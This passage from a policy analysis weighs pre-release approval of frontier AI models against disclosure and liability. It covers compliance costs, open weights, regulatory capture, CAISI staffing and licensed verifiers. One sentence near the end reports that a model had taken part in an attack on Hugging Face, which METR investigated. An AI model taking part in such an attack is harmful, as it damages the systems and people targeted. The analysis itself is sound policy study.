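These numbers deserve little confidence, because a language model's guess about paperwork is not evidence of what a company will spend. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". His RAISE figures also assume an outside audit requirement, which New York did not enact. But official estimates can be badly wrong too. He cites a Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, one of which was too low by as much as $270 million.

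Even the high estimates are small compared with the cost of training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a model trained with 10^26 operations at around $100 million. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a Californian assessment that Rinehart uses, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000, or less than 0.3 percent of the training cost. At $395 an hour, the highest contractor rate he mentions, the share would be about 1.1 percent. It should fall at the frontier, where training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects that single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

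*Red Teaming AI Policy* also cites a prediction that the EU Act could add as much as 17 percent to development costs, which would be $17 million for a $100 million model. But €400,000 is 17 percent of only about €2.4 million, so the percentage probably describes much smaller projects.

Size thresholds protect most small companies from even these costs. The heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only above $500 million in revenue. Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue to compute or training cost for identifying start-ups, but they note that one company with few employees reached $500 million in annualized revenue in about 15 months. For a company that size, $283,000 would be less than 0.06 percent of revenue.

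Compute thresholds protect small companies less well, and the protection weakens over time. Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb", because chips have become about 1,000 times faster in ten years. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $10 million, the same $283,000 would be nearly 3 percent of the training cost. A start-up that adapts someone else's open model may also not know whether to count the original developer's operations as its own. A rule could address this by covering only developers who add a lot of compute themselves. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* calculates that adding more than 15 percent of the original compute to a 10^26 model would cost over $15 million, which probably only large organisations could afford.

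These estimates are for rules that mostly require documents, so they don't show that start-ups could afford an approval process. Suppose a start-up has raised $150 million, spends $100 million of it on a model, and spends $10 million a month on staff and computing. It would run out of money after five months, before a six-month review ended and before it had sold anything. A large company could pay for the same wait out of its other revenue. Legislators could exempt the start-up, but its model might be just as dangerous as a large company's. A fixed deadline for decisions, or public funding for the tests, would be a better way to help.

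### Open-weight models

A proof requirement would burden developers who publish their weights the most, because safeguards would do little to help them meet it. If a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer might get permission to host it but not to publish it. Appenzeller says that the average start-up in a16z's portfolio that develops its own model builds on an existing one, for example by adapting it to legal texts. Fewer open models would therefore mean fewer products and less competition for companies that host their own models.

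In *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*, Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, accuses large technology companies of trying to restrict open-source development to extend their dominance. The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz argues in *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (2026) that open source is critical for security as well as competition. a16z invests in companies that use open-source models, so it has a financial interest in the debate. Appenzeller's claim that fear of liability has slowed American open-source work is plausible, but he gives no data to support it.

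The reply is that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which some information about an activity's effects becomes available only after it begins, when it is costly to undo. In the example above, a developer that could stop 90 percent of the harm from a hosted model would need a month of testing only if the risk exceeded 20 percent. If it published the same model's weights and lost that ability, that threshold would drop to 2 percent. Regulators therefore have a good reason to ask for more evidence before an open release.

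A proof requirement could still allow many open releases. A developer might host a model for several months, let outside testers retrain it and try to remove its safeguards, and publish the weights if they found no serious problems. If the rule applied only near the frontier, most small open models would be exempt. The main loss would be the most capable open models, which are the ones a thief or terrorist would most want.

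### Would foreign developers pull ahead?

Thierer and Chilson expected developers to move to other countries if audits and assessments became too bureaucratic. Moving would achieve little if the rule applied to everyone who sells in the American market, because developers would still need approval. They could more easily avoid a rule that covered only training done in the United States.

Foreign open models are harder to deal with, because people can download them regardless of American law. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face alone, and concludes that China leads in open-source AI even if American proprietary systems lead overall. Download counts don't measure how capable or dangerous a model is. But if a foreign model were as capable as an American one, blocking the American model would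 prevent much less harm, as the last row of the example shows.

This argument is weakest for a model that is well ahead of all others. No foreign substitute exists yet, so blocking the model would prevent more of the harm. The country could also lose some of its lead without falling behind, and a one-month review would shorten that lead by about a month. The argument is stronger if approval takes a year, or if the rule also slows the research that produces the next model.

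### Could liability do the same job more cheaply?

Most of these critics still want some law to apply to AI companies. Dean Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, declares that tort law suits rapidly changing technology better than licensing does. It would require safety plans only from companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months.

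In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability works well when companies understand the risk better than officials do, because companies will use what they know to avoid paying damages. It can also be cheaper to run, since courts get involved only after an accident. Regulation is better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims might never sue.

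Frontier developers do know more than officials, but a catastrophe could easily cost more than they own. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 4 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A month of testing would cost society $10 billion but halve the risk, preventing $20 billion in harm on average. The same testing would reduce the company's own expected damages by only $1 billion, since it can't pay more than it has. If the delay would cost it $2 billion in profit, it will skip the test. Its incentive to test is weaker still if the harm is an epidemic that victims can't trace to the model. The compulsory insurance Weil proposed would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

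Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that combining the two is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little, and liability is too weak when companies escape being sued or can't pay damages. That supports keeping ordinary negligence law alongside whatever rules apply before release.

Henry and colleagues compare liability, a power to withdraw products, and approval combined with that power. In their model, a company pays for tests before launch, and everyone learns more once the product is in use. An unregulated company would launch immediately and never withdraw. But strict approval can lead a company to abandon a valuable product because it must pay for so much testing. This is most likely when the public would receive most of the benefit. For such products, Henry and colleagues recommend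 lenient approval and no liability. They recommend strict standards and liability when the company already captures most of the benefit.

On those terms, an AI model that brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it should face a lower standard of proof. But the analysis assumes that harm builds up while a product is on the market and ends when it is withdrawn. That assumption fits a drug with side effects much better than an AI model that could help start an epidemic in its first week.

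In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) examine who should investigate a product's dangers. In their model, a company that investigates early has less money and staff for innovation, while the regulator can investigate only after launch. They conclude that the party with the lower costs should do most of the investigating. When the expected harm is large, they favour giving the regulator a generous budget and the power to impose high fines and ban a product without proof of harm.

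These powers can discourage companies from looking for dangers in their products. A company that reports a danger may avoid a ban, but the fine takes all the profit, so it gains nothing by investigating. To encourage investigation, the law has to leave the company some reward for reporting dangers, for example by limiting the fine. Figueroa and colleagues focus on products that companies can't easily modify after finding a danger. This fits published weights well, but not a hosted model that a developer can retrain or restrict. Their regulator can't act before launch, so they don't test pre-launch approval itself.

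### Who benefits from the rules?

Critics of Anthropic often say it wants regulation to hurt its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In March 2026 Sacks objected that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", as quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026).

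Regulatory capture usually means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Thierer and Chilson think the danger is greatest when an agency covers a single industry, because established companies help design the first rules and can use them to raise their rivals' costs. Anderljung and colleagues also saw a danger of capture because officials depend on developers.

But large developers have not consistently asked for binding rules. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and called for mandatory national rules in 2026. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, although its $100 million cost threshold would have exempted most start-ups. Anthropic persuaded legislators to weaken the bill but now supports letting the government block releases. Venture capital firms that oppose regulation have a financial interest too, because they own shares in companies that would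 have to comply.

A company might support a rule because it fears the technology, because it would rather follow one federal law than many state laws, or because the rule would hurt a rival. Outsiders can't tell which from its public statements, but the text of the rule is better evidence of whom it would help. An annual audit that applies only above $500 million in revenue does little to keep start-ups out, while an open-ended review of every model above a compute threshold could protect the companies that can withstand the delay.

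Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) makes a common argument in its headline, that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a fair answer to predictions that regulation would destroy the industry, but a poor answer to the charge of regulatory capture, because established companies would also thrive if the rules kept everyone else out.

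An approval process could also serve officials' interests rather than companies'. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that a government could use pre-approval to punish companies it dislikes, which is especially worrying for a product that generates speech. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, written after the June suspension, calls on Congress to pass a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures, much as Anthropic did.

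## Do regulators have the staff and skills to judge the evidence?

Requiring proof of safety only works if someone can judge the proof. The American agency closest to that job, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, gets about $10 million a year from Congress. That might pay for thorough reviews of a dozen models if the centre did nothing else. Several proposals would therefore give much of the work to private verifiers. This could bring in more experts, but officials would still need enough expertise to tell good verifiers from bad ones.

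### What each kind of rule asks of an agency

| The agency's job | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Receive documents | Secure storage and a few analysts | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Check compliance | Investigators who can compare a company's promises with its records | California's attorney general |
| Judge adequacy | Scientists who can design and repeat tests | The EU's AI Office |
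| Decide on release | The same scientists, working to a deadline | An approval regulator, which no frontier law has yet created |

A clerk could file the virology company's report in a few minutes, and a lawyer could compare it with the company's framework in a few days. Judging whether the model is safe enough would require a virologist to assess whether the laboratory tasks resemble making a pathogen, a statistician to assess what the small trial can show, and skilled attackers to test the repaired filters. Few people can do this work, and the companies under review also want to hire them.

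### What the agencies have now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration had renamed it CAISSI by October 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

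U.S. House members (2026) noted in an April letter that CAISI's $10 million came out of $55 million for NIST's AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says a loan from a federal technology fund adds about $5 million a year. It estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million.

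The administration has asked for roughly the minimal version. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for the centre, including funding for 34 new posts. With the extra money, the centre would aim to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, instead of four and five. These figures understate the centre's output because it also does work it doesn't publish, but they suggest it is far from reviewing every release.

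More money might not be enough to attract the right people. The request budgets salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for the new scientists and engineers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the same hearing Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, said the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. His separate bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis provides $20 million. He had proposed amendments to authorise $100 million and to let the centre hire enough technical experts, but the House Science Committee lists both as withdrawn.

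Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the annual appropriation of the American centre, CAISI, and more than three times its staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none that CAISI had found. This is a rough measure, since CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies didn't publish.

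Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but nobody in the government or at the companies has to listen to them. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic models days before the June suspension, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Reporting to the White House might give the centre more influence, but it could also make its findings easier to suppress, which would be a serious weakness if the centre decided which models companies could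 sell.

The EU's AI Office is larger, with more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. But that count included people who promote AI research and investment, and only one of the office's units is devoted to AI safety. The size of New York's office will depend partly on how much the state decides to charge large developers. California splits the work between its emergency office and its attorney general, who has to investigate like any other litigant, as Bonta's dispute with OpenAI over his subpoenas showed.

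### How many reviewers would approval need?

The average number of reviews under way at once equals the number of releases a year times the length of a review in days, divided by 365. Suppose developers release 40 covered models a year, and each review takes 60 days and occupies 15 people. About 6.6 reviews would then be under way on average, and the agency would need about 100 reviewers.

Developers also modify their models after release. If the agency had to review 200 modified versions a year instead of the 40 original releases, it would have 33 reviews under way at a time and need about 490 people. The cost column below uses IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, including overhead.

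| Releases to review each year | Reviews under way at once | Reviewers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 | 20 | $7 million |
| 40 | 6.6 | 100 | $35 million |
| 200 | 33 | 490 | $170 million |

The definition of a new model therefore affects the budget more than almost anything else. If it covers minor updates, the agency could have more reviews than it can handle. A looser definition would let a developer present a much more capable model as a small change, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

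These are averages, and companies tend to release models close together to match their rivals. If half of the 40 models arrived at the same time, a staff of 100 would need six months to review them. The agency would have to employ extra staff who were idle for part of the year, let a queue form or shorten the reviews.

Sixty days is also long compared with the time between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, with at least GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in between. That is about one model every ten weeks, so reviewing OpenAI's models alone would have occupied a team of 15 for most of those seven months. Faster reviews would help only if reviewers could still reach sound judgements, and a laboratory trial like the one in 2025 takes eight weeks before analysis begins.

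The FDA faced a similar shortage and solved much of it by charging drug makers. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they have paid fees that the agency spends on reviewing their products. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The FDA's drug centre employs thousands of people and aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. For AI, $35 million spread over 40 models would come to $875,000 each, less than 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Computing power and laboratory work would add to that, but frontier developers could clearly afford to fund their regulator.

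Fees bring a different problem, because companies that pay for reviews expect prompt answers. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding is right, a deadline can weaken a review even when the standard of proof stays the same, because a reviewer short of time may resolve doubts in the applicant's favour.

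### Private verifiers as a remedy

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed another way to find the experts in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would choose their own methods and compete for clients. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that lowered its standards.

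A private regulator could match technology companies' salaries and adopt a new test without waiting for a change in the law. But the government must be able to tell whether the scheme is working. With driverless cars, officials could compare the accident rates of vehicles certified by different private regulators. A regulator that certified frontier models carelessly might look as good as a careful one for years, because no model certified by either would have caused a catastrophe.

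California adopted a much weaker form of the idea on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations. An applicant must describe its methods and show that it has qualified staff and manages conflicts of interest. It may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

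The law doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations, and expressly allows them to release a model without an audit. It also states that designating an organisation isn't a state endorsement of any model. The main incentive to get an audit is that, if someone later sues the developer, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. An earlier version of the law, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have set up a commission to publish safety standards, including an advanced set that went beyond legal requirements. Under the signed law, which has no such commission, the state will recognise experts in assessing risk but won't decide how much risk is acceptable.

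Newsom signed a companion bill the same day. Under the version summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the bill covers without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

The independence rules for auditors got weaker as the bill advanced. One version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company days later. A general ban on conflicting interests might cover a prior understanding between the auditor and the company, but only if someone could prove it existed.

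Even a registry isn't cheap. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals what Congress gives the federal centre to test models.

### Licensing verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to what Hadfield and Clark proposed, because the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. The U.S. House text gives the new Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable risk in the models it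 assessed.

That second finding is very hard to make, because an official who couldn't judge whether a developer's tests were good enough would have trouble judging whether a verifier's were. Private verification should reduce the number of government scientists needed, though some would still be needed, because expert panels could advise on licences and the official would assess perhaps five or ten plans instead of dozens of models.

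The bill would also require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if the verifier misled the government, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. To keep the licence, it would bear the burden of proving that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

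The bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, a small firm might refuse the work, since one claim could bankrupt it. But the protection also removes a reason to be careful, so the threat of losing a licence has to deter careless work instead.

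Nobody knows how many qualified verifiers would apply. The largest developers would have to hire one starting a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. If no suitable organisation came forward, they could keep releasing models without a verifier. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

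Computing costs could make the shortage worse. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. There is no sign that this changed METR's findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI. But an investigator that can't afford to work without a company's help has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

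### Lessons from auditors and credit-rating agencies

Private checkers have failed badly before. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, so Andersen could have lost more than the audit fee by being strict. Credit-rating agencies did more widespread damage. Banks chose which agency would rate their mortgage securities and paid for the rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

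The market for AI verification could have the same weakness in a more extreme form. If three verifiers shared six very large developers equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its business. Developers wouldn't need to ask for leniency, because everyone would know which verifier had been difficult.

Several safeguards address this conflict of interest. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding, and it would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check an earlier one's findings. It would still let a developer choose its own verifier. Anthropic's framework suggests assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, which would go further.

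There is good evidence that those two measures can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

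The repeat measurements were possible because anyone with the right instrument can measure what comes out of a chimney. A second verifier can repeat the first one's tests of an AI model and would catch invented results, but it can't measure the probability of a catastrophe. The rating agencies had a similar problem when they assessed new products with little history. Like regulators at the time, they underestimated how far house prices could fall, and independent analysts with the same models might have made the same mistake. Better incentives would stop a verifier from hiding that a model is dangerous, but they wouldn't help one that has run every known test and still can't tell.

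### Does a shortage of experts favour disclosure?

Disclosure is cheaper to run. If one expert spent two weeks on each of 40 transparency reports, two people could read them all in a year, compared with the 100 reviewers in the approval example. Outsiders can help without being on the agency's payroll, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Mistakes by an agency that is still learning also do less harm, because misreading a report doesn't keep a useful model off the market.

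But those two people could only find problems that were visible on paper, such as a skipped test or a changed definition. They couldn't find out whether the virology company's filters would stop a skilled attacker, and California's emergency office couldn't order anyone to test them. If the reports were too technical for the officials who received them, an alarming result could go unnoticed until something went wrong. Disclosure would then fail for lack of expert staff, just as approval would.

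Understaffing would affect the two systems differently, however. An approval agency with too few staff must either let applications pile up, which companies and legislators can't ignore, or rush its reviews until they are worth little. A disclosure office with too few staff can fall behind for years without delaying any product, so hardly anyone has a reason to complain. An approval agency is therefore more likely to get the money it needs, but also more likely to face pressure to decide hastily in the meantime.

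The capacity argument is strong against reviewing every model and update, but much weaker against reviewing only the few models that go well beyond anything already available. Reviewing eight of those a year would take about 20 people and $7 million, on the assumptions above. Even if the true cost were five times higher, it would be well below the $100 million Obernolte thinks the centre will need. Someone would still have to pick the eight before their release, and would probably have to rely on what developers had disclosed about models still in training.
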